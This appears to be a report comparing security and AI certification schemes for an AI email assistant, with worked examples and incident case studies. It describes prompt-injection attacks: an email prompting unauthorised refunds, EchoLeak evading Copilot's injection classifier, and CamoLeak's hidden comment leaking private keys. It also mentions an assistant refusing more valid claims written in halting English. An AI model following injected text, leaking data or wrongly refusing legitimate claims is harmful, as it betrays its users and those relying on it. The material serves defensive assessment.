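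The guidance can still affect an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. If the company adopts one of the measures against prompt injection in ISO/IEC 27090 and lists it in its statement of applicability, the certification auditor can ask to see that measure in operation. A company can keep its certificate without using ISO/IEC 27090, as long as its own risk process meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001.

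## Risks of the model that SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 leave untested

If the example assistant is in scope for both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and the auditors find nothing wrong, the shops have good evidence about how the software company runs the assistant, but much less about how the model behaves. The table lists the model-specific risks. Codes with letters are SOC 2 criteria (C1 is the confidentiality category), and plain numbers are controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

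| Risk | Nearest criteria and controls | What an auditor would see | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection | CC3, CC7; 8.29 security testing | A risk register entry, records of attack tests, a working alarm | How often a new attack succeeds |
| Leakage through retrieval | CC6, C1; 8.3 access restriction, 8.12 data leakage prevention | Code that refuses to fetch another shop's record | What the model repeats from records it may read |
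| Data poisoning | CC6, CC8; 8.32 change management | A list of people who can edit the data, and their approvals | Whether someone has already planted material |
| Memorised training data | CC9, C1; 5.20 supplier agreements, 8.10 deletion | A contract clause, deletion records | What the model can reproduce |
| Fabricated output | PI1, if the company chose that category; no close match in Annex A | A weekly comparison of drafts with help pages | The error rate in all the other drafts |
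| Unequal treatment | PI1, if the company promised equal treatment; no close match in Annex A | Usually nothing | Who gets worse results |
| Unauthorised action | CC6, PI1; 5.15 access control | Refunds under the cap, from a permitted account | How many shoppers were owed the money |
| Silent model update | CC8, CC9; 5.22 changes in supplier services | The company's list of changes, the supplier's notices | Changes that nobody announced or noticed |

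### Attacks, leaks and training data

For prompt injection, an auditor can examine the alarm as well as the attack tests. In the example assistant, the alarm is code that switches off refunds at 700 requests a day. This works well against a weekend of copied attacks, but a single successful email only raises the day's total from 330 to 331. An auditor who triggers the alarm in a test copy will correctly report that it works, but the shops still won't know how many single attacks succeed.

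Leakage through retrieval is partly an access problem, which auditors know how to test, but a model can also leak data it was allowed to retrieve. For example, an employee may have written "suspected of false claims" on a shopper's account. When that shopper asks where a parcel is, the code correctly fetches the account, and the model may repeat the note in its draft reply. To find out how often this happens, someone has to plant distinctive notes in test accounts and search the draft replies for them.

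The usual defence against data poisoning is to control who can write to the data. An auditor can compare the list of people who can edit help pages with the staff list, but might never open the pages, since few companies review text as strictly as code. Checking a sample of employees' edits wouldn't help much if the company later trained a model on them. If an employee had planted 100 misleading edits among 50,000, a random sample of 25 would have about a 5% chance of including at least one, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. Neither the company nor its auditor can normally inspect the supplier's training data.

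A language model can also memorise parts of its training data and repeat them word for word. The supplier's contract forbids training on the shops' emails, so an auditor will read that clause and perhaps the company's yearly review of the supplier. These documents are evidence about how the supplier will treat the shops' emails, but they don't show whose details the model had memorised before the company started using it. A company that trains its own model can test for memorisation by planting invented addresses in the training data and then trying to get the model to produce them, but neither scheme specifically requires such a test.

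### Wrong drafts and undeserved refunds

In the example, an employee compares 100 drafts a week with the help pages, or 5,200 a year out of 2.4 million if every email leads to a draft. If five of the 5,200 are wrong, about 2,300 of the year's drafts are probably wrong. The result in the SOC 2 report could still be "no exceptions noted", because the control requires a weekly comparison and the employee made one every week. If the company left processing integrity out of its report, the auditor might not look at the comparison at all.

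Auditors have even less reason to check for unequal treatment. In the tests before release, the assistant's refusal rate for valid claims was 1.5 percentage points higher in halting English than in fluent English. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, and 3,000 valid claims a month arrive in halting English, the assistant refuses 45 more of them than it would if they were in fluent English. No criterion requires the auditor to ask for the difference in refusal rates unless the company promised equal treatment.

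An undeserved refund is hard to spot in a log. Suppose the assistant requests $60 for a lamp that broke, and then $60 for an undamaged lamp because an attacker's email contained a false finding of damage. Both entries show the same service account, a real order, an amount under the cap and an employee's click. An auditor can check all four details and find no fault with either refund. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to read the emails, which the company deletes after 90 days.

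A supplier can silently change what surrounds its model, such as the input filters, without changing the version's name. If a company's code names a dated version, the auditor sees the same line of configuration all year, even after such a change. Running a set of test emails every night might catch the difference, but a company that doesn't do this may have no record of the change to show an auditor.

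### Why the gaps exist

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 sets a limit on how often a model may fail, because both have to suit hospitals and payroll firms as well as makers of AI assistants. A fixed limit of 1% would be needlessly strict for a feature that suggests titles for help pages and far too lax for leaks of addresses. Both schemes leave the limit to the company, so two companies can get the same clean result with very different attack success rates.

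The evidence is also old by the time anyone reads it. A SOC 2 report covering January to June 2027 might come out in September. If the supplier retires the model in August, a shop that reads the report in November is reading about a period when the assistant used a different model. The evidence on change control is still useful, because the new model should have gone through the same approval, but any evidence about the old model's behaviour no longer applies. Certified products do change their models. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, used only OpenAI's models in 2025 but has since added Anthropic's Claude models, according to Neowin.

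The company's SOC 2 report normally leaves out the model's supplier under the carve-out method. Including the supplier wouldn't fill the gap, because the company's auditor would test the supplier's controls over staff access, deletion and changes. These controls protect the emails on the supplier's servers, but they have little to do with how often the model follows an instruction in an email.

Access controls check which account is making a request and whether that account has permission. An AI agent that follows an attacker's text still uses its own valid account or its user's, so the request passes. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) argues in a newspaper column that a company must check whether it allows the task, as well as who has logged in. Lee recommends separating permission to view data from permission to change it, and permission to write a message from permission to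 send it. An auditor can test that separation because ordinary code enforces it.

Some harms have nothing to do with information security, so ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't cover them. SOC 2 can go further, but the software company's commitments are to its customers, the shops. A shopper who loses a refund because the model misread halting English isn't the software company's customer and has no contract with it.

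### How much a good auditor can demand

Many auditors would say that this underrates SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, since both require the company to assess the risks relevant to its objectives. Prompt injection has topped OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications for more than one edition, so no company can plausibly call it irrelevant to an assistant that reads emails from strangers. A competent auditor therefore needs no new criterion to ask what the company has done about it.

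Baker Tilly makes this case in some detail for SOC 2. It says processing integrity calls for models that "consistently deliver reliable outputs". It also recommends that companies consider whether people can explain and trace a model's output, who may modify or retrain the model, and what staff would do if someone compromised the model. Baker Tilly sells audit services, so it has an interest in this reading, but the criteria are broad enough to support it. If every auditor followed this reading, several entries in the last column of the table would be shorter.

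How far the argument goes depends on what the company has already done. Consider three companies that each sell an assistant like the example:

- The first company's risk register doesn't mention prompt injection. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor can record a nonconformity, because the standard requires the company to identify its information security risks. A SOC 2 auditor can question whether the risk assessment meets the criteria.
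- The second company ran 300 attacks, saw nine succeed and made employees confirm every refund. An auditor can check that the confirmation step works and that someone with authority accepted the remaining risk.
- The third company saw 24 of its 300 attacks succeed and added no limits, because its own rules allow losses of up to $10,000 a year. At 20 hostile emails a month, it expects to lose about $1,900.

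The auditor is effective in the first two cases. In the third, the auditor can ask whether the company has allowed for a weekend of copied attacks, which may lead the company to reconsider. But if the company has a reasonable answer, the auditor can't reject an 8% attack success rate just because it is high.

The third company would be in a weaker position in a SOC 2 audit if its contracts promised that no shop could see another shop's records and its own tests had twice shown one shop's records to another. A SOC 2 auditor has to judge whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company will meet its commitments, and the two leaks would be evidence that they don't. Unless the company fixed the problem, the auditor could issue a qualified opinion, meaning that the controls fell short in a particular respect. An auditor can therefore, in effect, reject a model's behaviour if it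 breaks a clear promise. Companies often promise to keep data separate, but few are likely to promise a limit on how often a model invents a return policy.

Time and skill also limit what an audit can test. An auditor with ten days for the whole company might spend half a day on the assistant, while the full test plan described earlier took experienced testers 15 days. In half a day, an auditor can read the attack results and ask hard questions about them, but can't find out whether a better attacker would have done more damage.

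A shop also can't easily find out which kind of auditor the company had. The list of tests in a Type 2 report at least shows whether the auditor looked at the attack results, but an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate looks the same whether the audit was thorough or superficial. The new points of focus in the AICPA's draft, which Umesh lists, might make auditors more consistent, but they also set no limit on failures.

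### Incidents in certified products

Serious flaws have turned up in AI products whose makers held certificates, but these incidents can't show that certification is useless. If 200 certified products each had a 2% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, and 50 uncertified products each had a 6% chance, the certified group would average four flaws and the uncertified group three, even though each certified product was a third as likely to have one. Well-known products also attract more researchers, who find more flaws.

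An incident can show that a particular failure is compatible with a particular certificate, provided the feature was in scope at the time. Public documents settle that question only partly:

| Feature and dates | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, January to May 2025 | Probably no Type 2 report | Not established | Certified from March 2025 |
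| GitHub Copilot Chat, June to August 2025 | Business and Enterprise plans in scope; chat on the website not established | Both plans in scope in 2024, and probably still in 2025 | Certificate held later; not established for these months |
| Binance's internal AI tool, October 2026 | Not established | Not established | Probably in scope |

#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it a "zero-click" vulnerability because the victim didn't have to click on anything. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories and documents among the data at risk and gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Field Effect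 knew of no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

Microsoft already had a control against this risk, a classifier designed to detect injected instructions, but the attack evaded it. An auditor who checked that spring would presumably have found, correctly, that the classifier was running, but that finding would not have helped a customer.

Microsoft (2025) announced in March that Copilot had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft therefore got the certificate after receiving the report of the flaw but before fixing it. This doesn't prove the certification body made a mistake, because a management system needs a process for dealing with reported flaws, and Microsoft did fix this one. But a customer who relied on the certificate in April was using a product with a critical flaw that Microsoft knew about.

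Copilot's coverage under the other two schemes is less clear. Microsoft says in an undated update that Copilot has been included in SOC 2 Type 1 audits and that Type 2 coverage is planned for 2026, so a Type 2 report probably didn't cover Copilot when the flaw was open. A customer could easily have assumed that one did, because Microsoft has Type 2 reports on Office 365 that span all five categories. Microsoft also lists Office 365 among the services in scope for ISO/IEC 27001, but the listing doesn't show whether Copilot was in scope in early 2025.

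Copilot passed its next ISO/IEC 42001 audit in March 2026 with no nonconformities and no suggested improvements, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak ten months earlier, so the clean audit is consistent with that flaw having existed, but it is weak evidence that no similar flaw remains. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. They all combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way of sending data out. An audit of management processes doesn't remove that combination from a product's design.

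#### GitHub Copilot Chat

The second flaw is better evidence, because more is known about the product's certification. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that a hidden comment could take control of GitHub Copilot Chat's responses. SecurityWeek reports that Mayraz got it to leak cloud access keys and details of undisclosed security flaws from private code repositories, and could also influence the answers other users received. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives the flaw a severity of 9.6 out of 10.

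Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* points out that Copilot has the same permissions as its user. When it opened a private repository, it was using access the user already had, so a review of access rights would have found nothing to correct.

GitHub's Type 2 reports had covered Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise since the period that began in April 2024. ConductAtlas's copy of GitHub's Copilot Trust Center also lists a SOC 3 report, a short public version of a SOC 2 report, for April to September 2025. During those six months, Mayraz found the flaw and GitHub fixed it.

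It is unclear whether the 2025 report covered the chat on GitHub's website, where the flaw was. When GitHub announced its first Copilot report in 2024, it listed chat in the editor, on the command line and on mobile, but not on the website. The system description in the 2025 report would show whether GitHub had added it, but GitHub makes its SOC 2 reports available only to customers.

If the website was in scope, an auditor could have counted the episode as evidence that GitHub's control on reported flaws operated effectively, even though the product leaked private code in the same six months. Such a control typically requires the company to record reported flaws, rate them and fix them in a reasonable time. Mayraz reported the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for such reports, and GitHub had turned off images in Copilot Chat by 14 August, which blocked the attack. Fixing a critical flaw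 within about ten weeks might well meet the requirement.

#### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was far more costly but is harder to interpret. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report. Hackers posing as an employer persuaded an engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to drain the exchange's wallets.

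Binance announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a post on 20 December 2025, which Live Bitcoin News reproduces. According to the press release in FF News' *Binance Advances Responsible AI With ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, the certificate covers the company's internal use of AI and the AI systems it designs and deploys, so an internal AI tool was probably in scope. The certificate's scope statement would be firmer evidence than a press release, especially if Binance introduced the tool after the audit.

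The press release also mentions ISO 27001 but doesn't give the certificate's scope. Binance Bahrain has renewed an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its local business, and City AM's *Binance handed keys to France, Bahrain and UAE with ISO awards* describes earlier certificates for three countries. Binance.US has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, but it is a separate exchange from the one the hackers robbed. None of these documents shows that an auditor had examined the AI tool.

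It is also unclear whether the model itself failed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that no other step required a model. Neither Constantin nor Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) explains whether the hackers tricked the tool's model or used the tool as the engineer could have.

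If the hackers tricked the model, the theft belongs in the same category as the two Copilot flaws. If they only used the engineer's access, it was a failure of ordinary access control, which auditors test under both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Ordinary access control certainly failed in another part of the attack. According to Muncaster, one of the two developers had a token on their computer that let its holder deploy software, and the hackers used it to launch the theft. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, a sensible precaution in either case.

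## Certifications written for AI systems

Standards bodies and private organisations have written certifications that address some of the gaps in SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Of the four schemes in the table, AIUC-1 is the only one in which the certifier itself attacks the product.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | What they examine | How often | What a pass means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
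| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system for AI | A certification body | Policies, risk and impact assessments, samples of records | Yearly, with a full audit every three years | The system meets the standard |
| STAR for AI | Controls on an AI service | The company or an outside auditor, depending on the level | Controls, compared with the AI Controls Matrix | At least yearly for outside audits | The controls match the matrix |
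| HITRUST's AI security assessment | Security controls on an AI system in use | An outside assessor, whose work HITRUST reviews | Policies, procedures, samples of what staff did | Every one or two years | The scores reach HITRUST's threshold |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent that the vendor chooses | An auditor for the controls, AIUC for the agent | Controls, and the agent's response to attacks | Yearly audit, tests at least quarterly | The agent and its controls meet AIUC's criteria |

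### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the method of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI, including the scope, the statement of applicability and the certification audit. The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the company considers how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. In the example, the people affected include the shopper who loses a refund because the model misread halting English. An auditor can ask why an impact assessment ignores such shoppers.

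Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company still decides what counts as passing. One of the 38 controls in Annex A calls for the company to document how it tests an AI system and by what criteria. The company could require refusal rates within three percentage points of each other, as the team did for the example assistant, or within ten. The certifier checks that the company ran the test and followed its own rule. A product can therefore have a critical flaw while its maker holds the certificate, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in spring 2025.

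Microsoft obtained that certificate before there was an international standard for auditors of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in late 2023, and until mid-2025 certification bodies relied mainly on the general rules for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) then released ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. BSI, which publishes standards and sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, expects the new standard to give companies accredited auditors with consistent skills and enough rigour. The standard has a section on outside technical experts, so a certification body without a specialist in prompt injection can bring one in, but a shop can't tell from the certificate whether it did.

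### The AI Controls Matrix and HITRUST

The AI Controls Matrix is a list of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The STAR for AI programme is based on this list. Companies publish their results in a public registry, which also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

The matrix's instructions for auditors are more specific about AI than the current SOC 2 criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration tests by independent specialists. It also calls for an independent audit at least every 12 months and further assessments after significant changes. If the software company's own engineers had written and run all 300 attacks on the example assistant, an auditor following these instructions should ask why no independent specialist had tested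 it.

The auditor may rely on earlier reports to assess the company that supplies the model. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* suggests examining SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports where they apply, but these reports have the limits already described.

An accountant can add the matrix to a SOC 2 report because the AICPA allows extra criteria in the same examination. Accountants call the result a SOC 2+ report. A shop can read each additional test and its result in the report, which a registry entry alone doesn't include.

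HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certificates are common in health care, offers an AI security assessment as an addition to its ordinary certificates. To score a company on the draft requirement for security testing, for example, the assessor first looks for a policy, then checks whether the company measures how well its countermeasures work and how often it deals with the problems it finds (HITRUST). Under the draft requirement on training data, assessors should also use samples where possible to confirm that staff followed the procedure (HITRUST).

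For the example assistant, an assessor would want to see the nine forbidden refunds in 300 attacks and what the team did about them. A company that ran the tests and ignored the results should lose points. But the score measures the company's process, so a company with a high attack success rate could score well if it had formally accepted the risk.

If the software company has STAR for AI or a HITRUST certificate, a shop has more reason to believe that the company tests its assistant and acts on the results. Under both programs, the company or testers it hires run the attacks, so the certifier still doesn't give the shop an attack success rate.

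### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, describes the controls in detail. Some resemble those checked in a SOC 2 audit, such as naming a person who approves each significant change. Others concern the agent's behaviour, such as preventing fabricated answers and keeping one customer's data out of another customer's conversations. The controls that apply depend on what the agent can do, so an agent that only writes text has different requirements from one that can run code.

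AIUC describes its certification process in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An AIUC-accredited auditor assesses the controls, and AIUC tests the agent. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC's staff first help the vendor fix any gaps in its policies, practices and technology. AIUC then tests the agent in production for fabricated output, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful output. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether it conforms to the standard. According to Sensiba, which sells these audits, the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. A SOC 2 auditor may look at code and logs too, but the criteria leave that to the auditor's judgement.

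The audit is annual, and testing continues between audits. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement for outside experts to evaluate an agent's tool calls at least every three months. The standard also changes every quarter, according to Sensiba. AIUC's submission refers to the release of 15 July 2026, so a certificate from spring 2026 would be based on an earlier version.

AIUC's submission uses an unauthorised refund as its illustration, which makes it easy to apply to the example assistant. Codes starting with D belong to the reliability area:

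| Control or test | Evidence for the example assistant |
| --- | --- |
| D003.1: the agent can use only approved tools | The list of three tools in the code |
| D003.2: limits on the rate or size of transactions | The $100 cap, and the switch that turns off refunds at 700 requests a day |
| D003.3: records of tool calls | The logs |
| D003.4: human approval of sensitive actions, if the vendor selects it | An employee's click on each refund |
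| D004.1: an independent test of tool calls | Attempts to obtain forbidden refunds, read restricted data or get decisions outside the assistant's scope |

Human approval is a supplemental control in the illustration. Release of the example assistant was conditional on this control, so a shop should check whether the vendor selected it.

A shop should also find out whether the tester counts all the forbidden refunds that the model submits for approval or only those that are paid. If the shop's employees approve refunds without reading the requests, the shop should use the first count.

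Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells a customer-service agent, also lists weak escalation controls among the risks AIUC-1 covers. Escalation means passing a case to a person, as the example assistant should do with medical questions.

### The AICPA's partnership with AIUC

According to Bramwell, the AICPA and AIUC announced an assurance certification in October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined. The certification is separate from the AICPA's draft criteria, which would bring AI into ordinary SOC 2 reports.

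SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other reasonably well. For the example assistant, the SOC 2 part could cover who can edit the system prompt, whether someone approved each change and how the company reviews its suppliers. The AIUC-1 part could cover whether an attacker's email leads to a refund.

Who signs which part is less clear. Only a CPA may sign a SOC 2 opinion, and in July AIUC issued the AIUC-1 certificates itself. If the partnership keeps both arrangements, an accountant signs the opinion on the company's controls and AIUC signs the certificate for the agent. One firm could do the audit work for both, because Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced on 4 November that it is fully accredited for AIUC-1 assessments. The company would then need to hand over its access lists and change records only once. BSI also audits AIUC-1's operational controls, but it isn't an accounting firm,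 so a company that chose it would still need a CPA for the SOC 2 part.

A shop should therefore check which assessor's conclusion covers the attack tests. An accountant can give a favourable opinion on access and change control without having judged the quality of AIUC's attacks.

The dates may also differ, so the SOC 2 part may describe the assistant with an older model than the one AIUC last tested.

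### A managed process or a tested product

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of assessment, which is useful for comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with AIUC-1 (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Confirmatory assessments check how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, while robustness assessments use independent methods. A confirmatory assessor of the example assistant might rescore a sample of the 300 stored results or repeat some of the attacks. A robustness assessor would write new attacks.

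An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is closer to a confirmatory assessment, though usually a shallow one because the auditor has to cover the whole management system. AIUC's tests are closer to a robustness assessment and could reveal a weakness the company never thought of. An auditor who checks the company's own tests would probably miss it.

But a test result is soon out of date. Suppose AIUC tests the example assistant on 1 March and the supplier changes the model on 15 March. By the next test on 1 June, the assistant will have handled about 500,000 emails with a model that AIUC hasn't tested. Under a good management system, the company would repeat its own tests in March, before the change reached the shops.

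A management system can also cover every AI feature a company sells. If the software company adds an assistant for phone calls and another for product reviews, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a broad scope shows that the company has a process for assessing them. An AIUC-1 certificate for the email assistant doesn't show how the other two behave. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more useful than recent attack results to a shop that expects to buy whatever the company launches next, but less useful to one that uses only the email assistant.

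### Which gaps close for the example assistant

The table covers the risks that SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 leave untested. It omits STAR for AI and HITRUST because their effect is similar for most of these risks. In both, an auditor asks to see the company's own tests and what it did about the results.

| Risk | What ISO/IEC 42001 adds | What AIUC-1 adds | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
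| Indirect prompt injection | A documented way of testing for it | AIUC's attacks every quarter | How the assistant copes with an attacker who studies it |
| Leakage through retrieval | An assessment of the harm to shoppers | Controls on personal data and on data from other customers, with leak tests | Notes that the model may read but shouldn't repeat |
| Data poisoning and memorised training data | Records of where training data came from | Checks on the model's supplier | What the model already contains |
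| Fabricated output | Test criteria, which the company sets | Outside tests every quarter | The error rate on each shop's return policy |
| Unequal treatment | An assessment of who could lose out | Tests for harmful output | Small differences in refusal rates |
| Unauthorised action | A named person responsible for the assistant | Limits on tools, and outside attempts to misuse them | Refunds for false claims that look honest |
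| Silent model update | A process for planned changes | Another test within three months | Changes between tests |

AIUC-1 does the most to close the gap on prompt injection. Fieldguide (2026), which holds the certificate, explains that the attack scenarios come from real-world incidents, so they should resemble what many attackers try. However, Nasr and colleagues found that good results on standard scenarios are weak evidence of how well a defence will withstand attackers who adapt to it. A team can reuse standard scenarios on hundreds of agents with little effort, but designing attacks for one assistant takes days of skilled work.

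Unequal treatment is the hardest problem to catch with general tests. A tester looking for harmful output might notice an insulting reply, but a difference of 1.5 percentage points in refusal rates isn't visible in any single email. To have a good chance of detecting it, a tester would have to send about 3,000 valid claims in fluent English and as many in halting English.

A general test can also miss invented return policies, because the tester has to know each shop's policy to recognise a false one. An agent that invents no policies for a sample shop may still invent one for a shop whose help pages contradict each other.

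### Criticisms of AIUC-1

#### The vendor chooses the agent

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which to certify, and which tools and data the certificate covers. Suppose the software company sells one assistant that only drafts replies and another that pays refunds. It could certify only the safer one and display the badge on its home page, where buyers might assume it covers both. The Cloud Security Alliance now lets certified organisations add an AIUC-1 mark to their registry listing, which could cause the same confusion if the listing doesn't name the certified agent.

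AIUC says the certificate applies to "identified agentic systems". In its July submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed a definition of an AI agent and argued that an assessment should define the complete system, including prompts, tools, permissions and human approval. If certificates follow that advice, a buyer can see exactly what AIUC tested. The vendor would still choose which agent to submit, just as companies choose the scope of a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

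#### AIUC accredits the auditors

For ISO/IEC 42001, an outside body accredits the certifier. AIUC accredits AIUC-1's auditors itself, so Zeltser concludes that the scheme rests on AIUC's own authority. An auditor that displeased AIUC could presumably lose its accreditation. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same pressure as in SOC 2.

AIUC has chosen established audit firms. Schellman was the first certification body that the US accreditation body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and three bodies have accredited BSI for that standard. This is some evidence of competence, but the accreditation bodies do not oversee how the firms audit AIUC-1.

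#### AIUC helps the vendor, then tests the agent

AIUC's staff help a vendor fix its gaps before AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. The general rules for management-system certifiers forbid them from advising a client on a system they certify, because they would be judging their own advice. If AIUC's staff help engineers fix the failures that a set of scenarios revealed, a good result on similar scenarios is also weaker evidence of how the agent would handle other attacks.

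A vendor might reply that the help makes its product safer, and that this is the purpose of certification. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise. That keeps the audit of the controls independent, but AIUC still runs the attack tests. AIUC could answer the objection by having an outside firm repeat a sample of its tests with new attacks.

#### AIUC sells insurance

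AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it to credit ratings, where a bond's issuer pays the rating agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, this was one reason why agencies rated many risky bonds too highly.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. The rating agencies, by contrast, didn't have to pay when a bond they had rated highly defaulted. How much this helps depends on figures that buyers don't normally see. Suppose a vendor brings AIUC $60,000 a year in fees and premiums, and passing a weak agent raises AIUC's expected payouts by $10,000. AIUC would still be $50,000 better off if it passed the agent. The incentive is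 absent when a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, and for harm the policy doesn't cover. Some harm may also never lead to a claim, such as when a shopper's address reaches a violent ex-partner.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in assurance. It warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence. The warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because AIUC tests every agent it certifies. If its test scenarios miss an attack, all the certified agents could be vulnerable to it.

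#### Some controls need only documents

The safety and society controls call for judgement, and Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy some of them. Resilient Cyber strongly favours AIUC-1 but finds its safety area opaque and subjective, and doubts that most companies can think through harm to society. These concerns matter less for the example assistant than the tests of refunds and leaks do, but they would matter more for an agent that gives health or financial advice.

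### Published results and evidence on incidents

AIUC lists its requirements in a public registry, but it doesn't appear to publish a numerical pass mark or the test results of individual agents. An agent that failed 3 of 3,000 attacks and one that failed 90 could both be certified if AIUC accepted both results. Zeltser advises buyers to ask the vendor for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

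AIUC itself advises more openness than that. It recommended that the Financial Stability Board's case studies state the test method, the acceptance criterion, the findings and the residual risk. A vendor that gave shops the same details with its certificate would answer most of their questions. AIUC also argues that certification neither guarantees safety nor shows that a customer has set up the product properly. The customer has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

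The other schemes don't publish a pass mark for a model's behaviour because they don't have one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no score, and a HITRUST score measures how well a company carries out its controls.

No independent study appears to have shown that any of these schemes reduces incidents. Most of the favourable accounts come from organisations with a stake in the schemes, though they may still be right. Schellman, BSI and Sensiba sell the audits, and Fieldguide holds a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance contributes to AIUC-1, and KPMG has had one of its own AI products certified.

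A convincing study would be difficult. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so their agents might have fewer incidents even if certification did nothing. Serious incidents are also rare, so a study would need many agents. If certification halved the share of agents with a serious incident in a year, from 4% to 2%, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 certified and 1,100 uncertified agents for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to learn of incidents that companies prefer to keep private. AIUC may eventually have some of this information, because its clients have to report a loss to claim on their insurance. For those claims to be useful as evidence, an outside analyst would have to compare them with losses from similar agents that AIUC hasn't certified.

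## Judging a supplier's report or certificate

A shop that wants to use an AI feature usually has to judge it from the supplier's documents, such as an 80-page SOC 2 report or a one-page ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A team that builds on another company's model has to judge the model's host the same way. Either can find out in about an hour whether the documents cover the feature and what they leave out.

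### Reading the documents

A reader can go through a SOC 2 report in six steps:

1. Look for the feature in the system description, under the name on the invoice. The supplier's name on the cover isn't enough. If the description mentions only "the platform", ask the supplier in writing whether that includes the feature.
2. Compare the reporting period with the feature's launch date and with today's date. For the months since the period ended, the reader has at most a bridge letter, which no auditor has tested.
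3. Read the auditor's opinion. The words "except for" usually mark a qualified opinion. An adverse opinion means that the problems are too widespread for readers to rely on the controls, and a disclaimer means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to reach an opinion.
4. Read the table of tests, because a clean opinion can accompany several failed ones. Check how the auditor tested each control. "Inquired of management" means that the auditor asked the company, and the Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed report may rely too heavily on such answers.
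5. List the carved-out suppliers, whose controls the auditor didn't test. For an AI feature, the model's host should normally be on the list or in the audit, unless the company runs the model itself. Ask for the host's own report.
6. Copy out the duties left to customers and give each one to a named employee. The auditor's conclusions assume that customers carry them out.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate takes less time to check than a SOC 2 report. The reader checks the scope line, the expiry date and the certification body's accreditation, then asks that body whether the certificate is still valid. The statement of applicability, which lists the supplier's controls, should be more recent than the feature.

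### A report that covers the company but not the assistant

Suppose a shop is considering the example assistant in mid-November 2027. The assistant's web page displays a SOC 2 logo, and the software company promptly sends a genuine report that a competent auditor signed. In this version of the example, the company left the assistant out of its report:

| Part of the report | Invented content | What the shop can conclude |
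| --- | --- | --- |
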